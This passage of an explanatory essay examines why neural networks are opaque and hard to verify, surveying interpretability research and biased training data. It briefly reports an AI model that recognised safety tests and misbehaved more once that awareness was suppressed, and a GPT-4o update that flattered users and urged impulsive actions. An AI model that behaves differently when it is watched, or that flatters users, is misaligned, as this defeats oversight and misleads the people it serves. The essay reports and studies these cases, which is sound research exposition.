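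A decision tree with a million branches is a hard case for these definitions. If the tree is balanced, 20 yes-or-no questions are enough to reach any of its million or so end points, so a single output has a short explanation. Søgaard still counts such a tree as opaque, because the definition concerns why the model gives its outputs *in general*, and nobody can survey a million paths. Creel similarly denies that one traceable path makes a whole system transparent. The 20 answers may be all that matters to a patient who wants to know the reason for one diagnosis, but they are of little use to a safety engineer, who has to know what the tree will do with every patient.

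Søgaard then proposes a "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small model is inference-opaque, but admits to having no proof that size is the only cause. The hypothesis fits ALVINN, whose four hidden units Pomerleau could largely explain. The Game of Life seems to be a counterexample, since it is opaque despite its tiny set of rules. But a run of the game involves many cells and steps, so the hypothesis might still hold if "size" meant the length of the calculation instead of the number of parameters.

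The test is weak because it adds properties one at a time. When a critic objects that many nonlinear steps in a row are hard to follow, Søgaard replies that the difficulty is due to size. But a thousand layers that only multiply and add reduce to one straight-line formula, which two numbers describe completely if there is a single input. With a cutoff at zero between the layers, they may not reduce to anything so short. In this example, size and nonlinearity together produce an opacity that neither would produce alone. Søgaard answers a general version of the objection by pointing out that some networks lack nonlinear steps and that other large, batch-trained methods are reputed to be transparent. This shows that the combination is not unique to networks, but it leaves open how much of their opacity comes from it.

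The practical conclusion is better supported. Rounding a network's values or straightening its curves will not make it clearer if the result is still enormous. Some methods can remove 95% of a network's parameters with little loss of accuracy, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000.

Søgaard also compares the opacity of networks with that of people. A doctor who has seen sleep apnoea only in patients with bushy eyebrows may diagnose it partly by eyebrow without being aware of it. Nobody can inspect the doctor's reasoning step by step, as they can a network's calculation. When a network replaces a person's judgement, this is a fair reply to people who demand transparency only from machines. The reply is less useful when the network replaces a calculation, as it would in structural design.

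### How a network works and what it has learned

The philosopher Florian Boge draws a different distinction. In Greif's summary, *how-opacity* means having no insight into how a model operates, and *what-opacity* means having no insight into what it represents. Boge thinks networks share how-opacity with computer simulations, but that what-opacity is special to machine learning. People who write a simulation start with ideas about the thing they are simulating, so they know what its quantities stand for, whereas people who train a network start with data and may not know which patterns the network has learned to use.

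For example, in 2014 Pierre Baldi and colleagues trained networks to pick out particle collisions that might reveal new particles. Physicists normally help such software by calculating informative quantities from the raw measurements, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it could be detected. Older methods did much worse without these quantities. A deep network did nearly as well without them, and Baldi and colleagues concluded that it had learned the same information from the raw measurements. A physicist could know every detail of how that network was trained and still not know what information it had learned to use.

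Søgaard doubts that networks are special in this respect, since other methods also learn quantities that nobody chose. The two divisions also do not quite match. Søgaard's training-opacity is about where the parameters came from, and inference-opacity is about what they do now. An engineer who learns that ALVINN is responding to grass has reduced its what-opacity and can partly explain its steering, but still doesn't know which training images caused this.

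The many definitions of opacity may not all concern the same problem. Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, treats this question like a medical diagnosis. The symptoms are the difficulties scientists report, such as being unable to predict a model's outputs accurately. Humphreys's proposed diagnosis is that there are too many steps to know. Beisbart concludes that this applies to some forms of machine learning and explains part of the trouble. Another cause is that researchers lack informative higher-level descriptions of the models. Researchers could continue to use "opacity" for all the difficulties, or reserve it for whichever problem turns out to explain most of them.

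The missing descriptions are important to the comparison with bridges. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and someone reading it would still have to find the temperature and the turbulence in it. Physicists already have those concepts for water, and engineers have comparable concepts for steel. The 6-metre beam contains more than a thousand trillion trillion atoms, far more than any network has parameters, but an engineer can calculate a bending moment without considering any of them. Size makes a thing opaque only when nobody has a shorter description that is accurate enough for the purpose, and interpretability research is largely a search for such descriptions of networks.

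### Opacity, randomness and unreliability

Opacity is different from randomness, although opaque systems can seem random. A program that simulates a fair die gives random results, but its workings are easy to understand. A network with fixed weights does the same arithmetic whenever it receives the same input, and its output is the same apart from small rounding differences. In language models, the software usually picks each token at random, using probabilities the network calculates. An operator can turn this off and always take the most likely token, but it is just as hard to explain why that token was the most likely. Developers can also store the random numbers used in training and repeat the training exactly, but they would understand the second network no better than the first.

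A process can be opaque without being unreliable. According to an earlier post on Humphreys at Crooked Timber (2026), physicists used Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a result from many random trials, even when nobody could in practice follow them. This does not prove that the physicists were right to use them, or settle whether anyone can justifiably trust a process they cannot follow. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues that scientists can reach justified breakthroughs with opaque networks, because the network is only one part of a longer process of discovery.

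A transparent system can be unreliable. Martin Marietta's rule for finding the road was easy to read but would have failed on dirt. A reader could have foreseen that failure, but people can miss errors even in readable code. Creel describes how cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project that maps galaxies, calculated the same quantity with CLASS and CAMB, two standard software packages that people had written and other cosmologists had long relied on. The results disagreed, and the comparison uncovered coding errors that the field had not known about.

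## Whether the whole can be checked through its parts

Engineers usually check a large system part by part. The 6-metre floor beam pushes down on each of its supports with 108 kN, and an engineer designing the column underneath needs that number and almost nothing else about the beam. One person can test the steel, another can calculate the beam and a third the column, and engineers can combine the results to assess the building. This is possible because of *compositionality*, which means that people can understand and check the whole from its parts and the way they are joined.

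Linguists use "compositionality" for the way a sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its words, and *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) reviews neural networks that reproduce such behaviour. This differs from being checkable through parts, because a network can handle new combinations of words well and still have no parts that an engineer could check.

### What parts save

Suppose a program has ten parts, each with 1,000 possible states. Testing every state of each part separately takes 10,000 tests. Testing every combination takes 10³⁰ tests, which would take about 30 trillion years at a billion tests a second. Testing the parts separately can replace testing the combinations only if the engineer also knows how the parts affect one another. Turing's 1949 proof about the factorial program worked because the rule for combining instructions was as exact as the instructions.

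People can reuse a part that has passed its tests in other systems if they know what it does, even if they don't know how it works. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (2025), Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues expect trained systems to benefit from a similar division into parts. If developers could split a model into independent sub-models, they could verify these in parallel and finish sooner. They add that a system is safe only if all its components and all the interactions between them are safe. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge did not account for one such interaction, between the deck and the wind.

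### Boiten's argument

Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University, spent 20 years working on formal methods, which use mathematics and logic to check software against exact specifications. In a December 2024 article for BCS, the British computing institute, Boiten argued that large neural networks lack compositionality and that software engineers therefore have no way to manage them.

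The first premise is that a network has no internal structure that relates meaningfully to what it does. An exact formula gives the output of every unit, but the formulas and the wiring do little to explain the behaviour of the whole. This complaint is older than language models. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* quotes Kurd, who wrote in 2005 that a network's behaviour is "scattered across its weights and links" and that this makes it hard to interpret, which impedes its use where safety is critical.

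If there are no meaningful parts, there are no unit tests, and developers can test only the finished system, which they cannot do exhaustively. Even if each of ALVINN's 960 pixels could only be black or white, there would be about 10²⁸⁹ possible images. Ordinary software also has too many inputs to test. A computer might have to add any of about 10³⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers, but nobody needs to try them all because an engineer can check the circuit that adds one digit and the rule for carrying.

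Testers of ordinary programs also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. Code that no test has reached is an obvious place to look for faults. Boiten argues that coverage means nothing for a network because every computation involves the entire system. That is no longer literally true of every network, since DeepSeek-V4 uses about 3 per cent of its parameters to process any one token. But its developers did not assign a function to each group of parameters, so a record of which groups the tests had used would be a poor guide to which situations the tests had covered.

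Repairs are also hard to check. A programmer who corrects one function can usually work out which other functions depend on it, but retraining can change weights throughout a network. Pomerleau's first attempt to fix ALVINN's reliance on grass made the steering worse. Developers can still run an old test set on a new network, so Boiten's conclusion that regression testing (repeating old tests after a change) is impossible for such systems is too strong. However, they can't tell which behaviours the change might have affected, so they don't know what else to test.

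Boiten concludes that professionals should keep such systems out of serious applications, with two exceptions. One is a limited role inside a larger system that can reliably detect and manage their errors. The other is work such as weather forecasting, where people have always expected probabilities.

### The forecast of a dead end

Boiten also predicted that current generative AI was probably a dead end, and that exponential increases in data and effort would bring modest gains in plausibility and "no foundational increase in reliability", but said it would be welcome to see this proved wrong.

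As a forecast about capability, this has failed, because progress has been more than a modest gain in plausibility. By late 2026, less than two years later, large neural networks had produced computer-checked proofs of famous open problems in mathematics, and they often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The argument about verification does not depend on the forecast, because none of its premises concerns how well a system performs. A network that proves a hard theorem may still have no part that anyone can test separately. In mathematics this does little harm, because a separate program checks the proof, which falls under Boiten's first exception. Whether reliability has improved depends on what "foundational" means. Newer systems make fewer errors on many tasks, but their developers still cannot work out from a network's construction where its remaining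 errors lie.

### Why single neurons make poor parts

Interpretability researchers dispute the first premise. They think networks do have meaningful parts, which form during training and then have to be found. The obvious candidates are the individual units, or neurons. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), recalls that early work on image networks found some neurons that responded to wheels and others that responded to cars. A car neuron became active when wheel neurons in lower layers were active, which is the sort of structure an engineer would want.

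Most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. Robinson (2026), in *Can We Break Open AI’s Black Box?*, gives the example of a neuron that is active for both legal contracts and medieval history. Researchers attribute this to *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Suppose a network has to represent three concepts, Texas, music and tax, with two numbers. It can give each concept a direction in the plane, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

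- Texas = (1, 0)
- music = (−0.5, 0.87)
- tax = (−0.5, −0.87)

To measure how strongly a concept is present, a later layer multiplies each of the two numbers by the matching coordinate of that concept's direction and adds the results. If only Texas is present, the readings are 1 for Texas and −0.5 for each of the others. A cutoff at zero removes the negative readings, leaving the correct values, 1 for Texas and 0 for the others. All three concepts affect the first neuron, so someone who studied that neuron alone would find no single meaning in it.

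Concepts that occur together interfere with each other. If Texas and music are both present, the numbers add up to (0.5, 0.87) and both readings fall to 0.5. The arrangement works as long as few concepts occur at once, which is usually the case in text. A unit test of the first neuron would be of little use, because its value has no meaning without the second neuron's value.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defends neurons as useful parts, arguing that a small set of them can carry a behaviour. It tests this on subject-verb agreement. Researchers rank the neurons by how much they contribute to the right verb form, keep only the top ones, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. But even if a few neurons carry one behaviour, each of them may also do other jobs.

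### From features to a graph

To undo superposition, researchers look for the directions, which they call *features*, instead of the neurons. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the values in one layer of the original network as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the example above, it would turn (1, 0) back into "Texas, strength 1".

The autoencoder has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder gives every feature a score, keeps the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by its feature's direction and adds up the results. Training adjusts both halves until the sum is close to the original values. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies public autoencoders for a small language model. These keep 16 of 32,768 features for each token and miss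 about an eighth of the variation in one layer and a seventh in the next.

People or another AI system then label each feature by reading passages in which it is active. Amodei reports that Anthropic, the AI company he runs, found over 30 million features in a medium-sized commercial model, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the 30 million would be at most 3 per cent of the total.

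A dictionary of features does not show how one feature leads to another. For this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained features to take over the neurons' work. Each feature reads the values at one layer and helps to reproduce what the neurons there and in later layers would have put out. With the features in place of the neurons, the researchers have a *replacement model*, which they analyse one prompt at a time:

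1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on the tokens before it. They hold these patterns fixed.
2. They add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original values, so that the two models match exactly on this prompt.
3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. With the patterns fixed, this is simple multiplication: a feature with a value of 3 and a connection of weight 0.5 contributes 1.5.
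4. They work back from the output and drop whatever has little influence on it. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and error terms and costs about a fifth of the explanation.

The result is an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps from the prompt to one output token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. In one example, the model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses both a two-step route and a shortcut.

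### Testing a proposed mechanism

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, and the original model may work differently. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats such graphs as hypotheses to test through interventions, in which researchers strengthen or suppress a feature inside the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels before they measured anything. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, while the features that promote naming a capital hardly changed. The model then named other state capitals. They also suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

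An engineer would recognise this as replacing one module with another that has the same interface. Some other replacements fit less well, and swapping in a place that is not a US state required a stronger intervention.

These tests are fairly coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once, checked only whether the effects went in the right direction, and tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Some of the agreement is automatic, because the method holds earlier layers at chosen values. The effect on the model's final output is the most trustworthy evidence, and that effect was clear in the Dallas case.

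Interventions can also mislead by putting a network in a state that never occurred in training. Forcing one feature to zero may do this, and the network's reaction may then reveal little about how it normally works. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires that a faithful explanation predict the effects of interventions, and also that training have prepared the model for the altered states.

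### How much the explanations cover

To measure coverage, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons in a small 18-layer model with 10 million features. The replacement model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. They excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, so the two models may agree more often on ordinary text.

Error terms make the match perfect on any one prompt, but nobody can interpret them. In one representative graph, features and input tokens supplied 80 per cent of the input to the steps that mattered, and error terms supplied the rest. Only 61 per cent of the influence on the output travelled from the prompt entirely through features. This figure is lower because a path counts as explained only if none of its steps passes through an error term. Similarly, predictions about the effects of interventions were reasonably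 good one layer after the change but much worse over many layers.

Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight" into Claude 3.5 Haiku for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even these successes capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

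Some of the failures occur in cases a safety engineer would most want explained. In one test, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. The graph for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of error terms, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. The prompt was unlike the text on which they had trained the features. The graphs also left out how the model sets its attention patterns. When asked what year the Second World War ended, the model chose option B, and the graph showed only that B was the option marked as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added attention to the graphs four months later.

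Features are also unreliable as reusable parts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. They also found that they had mislabelled several features in addition problems. One that they had labelled "the sum ends in 5" responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They could correct these labels because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but checking every case is not possible for a feature connected with refusing harmful requests.

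Later results are mixed. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines models that grade text. The researchers corrupted the input, which destroyed the grade, and then restored the most important internal connections one after another. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 connections or fewer recovered nearly all of the grading signal. In one model, it recovered almost none of the signal on two tasks. The good results concern a single number on a fixed kind of task, which is much less than everything a model does. Different methods can also pick out different connections for the same behaviour.

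Li tested the step from one layer's features to the next, which is the closest thing here to a rule for joining parts. The test set single features to zero in five pairs of autoencoders for small models. In 74 to 89 per cent of cases, this changed which features the next layer's autoencoder selected. A standard attribution graph keeps the selection fixed, and in one pair its typical error was 74 per cent of the true change. Li's corrected graph, which selects the features again, reduced this error to 12 per cent.

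But the corrected graph was worse at predicting the model's output on verb agreement. A feature just below the cutoff has a value of zero, and a slight push makes it jump to a substantial value. When Li converted these jumps back into the model's own values, they added up to more than the model's actual change, so part of the abruptness comes from the autoencoder. This is reassuring about the model, but it makes features less suitable as parts, because an engineer needs parts in which small changes have small effects.

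### How far researchers expect to get

Amodei's essay of April 2025 is the best-known optimistic forecast. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability will be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, like an MRI scan in medicine. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. As early evidence, Amodei cites an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

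Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up on complete reverse-engineering by the end of that year. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons. The errors left by sparse features show no sign of going away. Networks also "self-repair" when researchers disable a component. Other components compensate, so the experiment understates what the disabled one normally does. Models now also work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so a single output token is a small part of what needs explaining.

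The team prefers to start from a practical problem and try the simplest method first. Its main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misbehaviour in a set of safety tests but had become good at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They had found a serious flaw in the tests without understanding most of the model.

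Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, does not see "a realistic world" in which people understand enough for robust guarantees, according to *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. The two camps disagree less about verification than their forecasts suggest. A scan that finds most problems would be very useful, but it would be more like inspecting a bridge than calculating its strength, because finding faults does not show that none remain. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, who come from both camps, agree that understanding these models is more like biology than engineering.

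Others want to build networks whose parts are easier to analyze separately. OpenAI trained language models in which most weights are zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. The DeepMind team sees no sign that such techniques will become efficient enough for the most capable models. Bryon Aragam, a statistician at the University of Chicago, is more hopeful, and told Robinson that even the largest network can have interpretability "baked in from the beginning". Aragam and colleagues have also added a small module with a few adjustable controls to an existing model without retraining it. The controls let a user change some chosen concepts predictably, but the rest of the model is unchanged.

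### From explanations to guarantees

A few researchers have tried to turn an explanation of a network into a proof about it. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues did this for very small networks, built like language models, that were trained to pick the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63 there are about 16.8 million possible lists, and the simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all of them. An explanation allows a shorter proof. If the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies it, a proof can put an upper bound on how much attention the other numbers get, and so cover many lists at once.

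Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding, and that more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees. But every weight contained small irregularities that no explanation accounted for. A proof must cover the worst case for each irregularity, and these worst cases add up over several steps. Gross and colleagues saw this as a main obstacle to proofs about larger networks.

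In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved to real language models by proving much less. Their main certificate covers attention heads, the components that produce the attention patterns. It guarantees that the token to which a head gives most weight stays the same under every change to the input up to a given size. In some cases, they also certified the model's next token. Most of the work used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters.

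| Property that stays the same | Largest change | Certified | No counterexample in a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head's top token, GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| Head's top token, GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| Head's top token, GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |
| Next token, among the 20 likeliest | 0.002 | 90% | 90% |
| Next token, among all 50,000 or so | 0.002 | 40% | not given |

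The last column is an upper limit on what any method could certify, and the gap widens with depth and size. For GPT-2 medium, each case took about 45 minutes.

The changes apply to the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, and they are tiny. By the researchers' calibration, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token. The certified region around a GPT-2 prompt therefore contains no other sentence, so a certificate for one prompt guarantees nothing about the same prompt with a word replaced.

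The certificates also differ in strength. Those for the first layer are proved mathematically. For deeper layers and for the next token, Zhang and colleagues estimated one source of error from samples and multiplied it by a safety factor, which was 2 for the next token in GPT-2. They searched 450 cases for a counterexample and found none. The safety factor is a reasonable engineering margin, much like a partial factor for steel, but the certificates that rely on it are estimates rather than proofs.

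The method can also distinguish between two parts that share a description. Earlier researchers had identified heads 1 and 10 in GPT-2's first layer as detectors of repeated words. The certificate proves that a head keeps its behaviour under small changes to a sentence. With changes of up to 0.0005, it held for head 10 on all 60 sentences with a repeated name, but for head 1 on only one. Head 1's behaviour under such changes remains unproved for the other 59. This is consistent with the earlier description, which concerned the sentences as written.

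Zhang and colleagues also certified several heads at once, and the certification for one group of three held on all 60 sentences. These heads are in the same layer and run in parallel. In a working mechanism, one head's output feeds into another head, and the researchers say their next step is to certify such combinations.

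## How skewed training data produces skewed outputs

Researchers can explain only fragments of what happens inside a large network, but its training data are easier to inspect, and many of its faults start there. Data are skewed when the mix of cases differs systematically from what the system will face in use, or when the labels (the answers recorded as correct) differ systematically from what it should learn. A system trained on such data may work well for most people and badly for a few, and a good overall test score can hide the difference.

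### How an average hides a minority

Most training minimises an average. *Just Train Twice* (2021), a paper on groups that trained systems serve badly, writes the quantity as

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

θ stands for the parameters, n is the number of training examples, and ℓ is the loss on an example with input xᵢ and right answer yᵢ. Every example counts equally, so training generally focuses on majority cases and ignores minority cases and rare events, according to *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022). Pomerleau's few bridge images were one such minority.

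Suppose a clinic gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, with all scores equally common, and treats everyone at or above a cut-off. Patients in group A need treatment from 50 upwards and patients in group B from 40 upwards, but the model may use only one cut-off. At 50, it makes no mistakes in group A and turns away a tenth of group B, the patients who score between 40 and 50. At 40, it makes no mistakes in group B and treats a tenth of group A unnecessarily. If group B makes up a share p of the patients, the overall error for any cut-off t between 40 and 50 is

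(1 − p) × (50 − t)/100 + p × (t − 40)/100

Raising the cut-off by one point corrects the decision for 1 per cent of group A and makes it wrong for 1 per cent of group B. This lowers the overall error as long as group A is larger. When group B makes up 10 per cent of the data, the cut-off with the lowest overall error is therefore 50. The error at that cut-off is 1 per cent overall but 10 per cent in group B.

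If group B's share rises to 20, 30 or 49 per cent, the best cut-off stays at 50. Once the share passes half, the best cut-off jumps to 40. The overall error does not reveal the jump, since it is 4.9 per cent both when group B's share is 49 per cent and when it is 51. Yet this small change in the data reverses the decision for a tenth of all patients, those who score between 40 and 50.

The jump occurs because all mistakes count equally. If each mistake counted in proportion to the distance between the patient's score and the right cut-off, the best cut-off would be 50 − 10p, which falls smoothly from 50 to 40 as p rises from 0 to 1. The result also depends on using a single cut-off for both groups. A large network could learn a separate cut-off for each group if its inputs identified the groups, but it would have fewer examples from group B. Among 1,000 patients, the 100 in group B have scores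 about 1 point apart and the 900 in group A about 0.11 apart, so the estimate of group B's cut-off would be about nine times less precise.

The disparity can also grow over time. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) considers products that developers retrain on data from their users. People the product serves badly may stop using it, so even less of their data goes into the next round of training.

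### Missing groups

In 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial products that label a face as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing test collections were of little use for comparing groups because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one widely used collection, IJB-A, and 86.2 per cent of another, Adience. So for *Gender Shades* (2018), they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter".

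| Product | Overall accuracy | Error, darker women | Error, darker men | Error, lighter women | Error, lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21 per cent of the faces but accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the mistakes. In IJB-A, these women made up only 4.4 per cent of the faces. With that mix and the error rates in the table, Microsoft's overall error rate would have been about 2.2 per cent instead of 6.3 per cent.

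The African portraits tended to be of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison using only the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses. Microsoft's product still failed on 23.8 per cent of darker-skinned women and made no mistakes on anyone else.

None of the companies disclosed its training data, so a shortage of darker-skinned women in the data is a likely but unconfirmed explanation. Skin colour alone cannot explain the results, because Face++ did very well on darker-skinned men. The researchers suggest that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

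Similar gaps have turned up in systems still in use. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software that British police use to search custody photographs. The test used pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 photographs, balanced by gender and ethnicity. When the person was in the database, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. When the person was not in the database, the software should have returned nobody above the match threshold, which sets how alike two faces must be. At a threshold of 0.8, it wrongly returned someone in 0.04 per cent of searches for White people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4 per cent for men and 9.9 per cent for women.

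The test measured the gap but did not trace its cause. The software was also an old version, and its maker, Cognitec, told Biometric Update that later versions had significantly less bias. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) applied the same test to the planned replacement, which made no errors in any group over a range of thresholds. At a much stricter threshold, the replacement found 95.3 per cent of Black men but 90.2 per cent of Black women. The test pictures were mostly of good quality, so these results may not hold for blurred stills from a security camera.

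Whoever chooses the threshold therefore partly decides how large the gap is. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that disparities also persist in the US standards agency's face recognition tests.

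### Labels that measure the wrong thing

A developer can have data on everybody and still train a system to do the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program used the previous year's insurance claims to give each patient a risk score. The hospital in the study automatically enrolled patients above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for a decision.

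Obermeyer and colleagues compared these scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of the scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

The program predicted what patients would cost, which its developers used as a stand-in for how much care they needed. But Black patients had less access to care, so insurers spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. In this sample, Black patients had 58 per cent more active illnesses than White patients, but their costs were only 12 per cent higher.

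The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test against its own labels would have found little wrong. The fault was in what its developers had specified. To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing White patients just above the enrolment line with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the line. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among enrolled patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

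More records of the same kind would only have made the program better at predicting cost. Changing what it predicted reduced the bias by 84 per cent, according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*.

Language models can also learn from poor proxies for quality. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so a thumbs-up is only partial evidence that an answer was good.

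OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but the trial also measured whether people liked the answers. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it within days.

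### Shortcuts

Shortcuts like the grass on Pomerleau's highway also occur in medicine. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2 per cent at the NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. Many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to leave their beds, and the software that labelled the hospital's images counted possible cases as pneumonia.

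The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random image with pneumonia than to a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect network has an AUC of 1. A network trained on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both places together, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined AUC could be higher than both because, in roughly three quarters of the pairs, the image with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without it came from the NIH, so a network could rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital had an AUC of 0.861.

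A second network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. Technicians place a small metal marker in the corner of an X-ray, and its appearance differs between hospitals, but most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital.

The pneumonia network scored 0.815 in Indiana, but only 39 images there showed pneumonia, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. An experiment by Zech and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5 per cent, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

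| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became more predictive, the networks' scores rose at the hospitals used for training and fell in Indiana. A developer who tested only at the training hospitals would have picked the network that did worst in Indiana.

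Networks trained to detect COVID-19 had the same problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models lost half of their predictive performance on images from new hospital systems. Models trained on data from a single region, which was expected to contain fewer shortcuts, also did poorly elsewhere. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, researchers removed several known clues, including large age differences and the position of the lungs in the image. The networks still learned to use differences between the data sources.

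Newer models can also answer medical questions without the evidence they are supposed to use. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) gave six models multiple-choice questions from medical journals that paired a short case description with an image, then removed the images. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5's score fell only from 80.89 to 67.56 per cent. A high score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can read medical images. The result does not prove that GPT-5 used an improper shortcut, since a doctor might also recognise some diseases from the description.

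### Why a sample test reveals weak steel

An engineer who doubts a batch of steel can pull a few bars apart to test their strength. If one bar in ten is weak, a random sample of 20 has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one weak bar. Testing will reveal the weakness even if the engineer doesn't know the cause.

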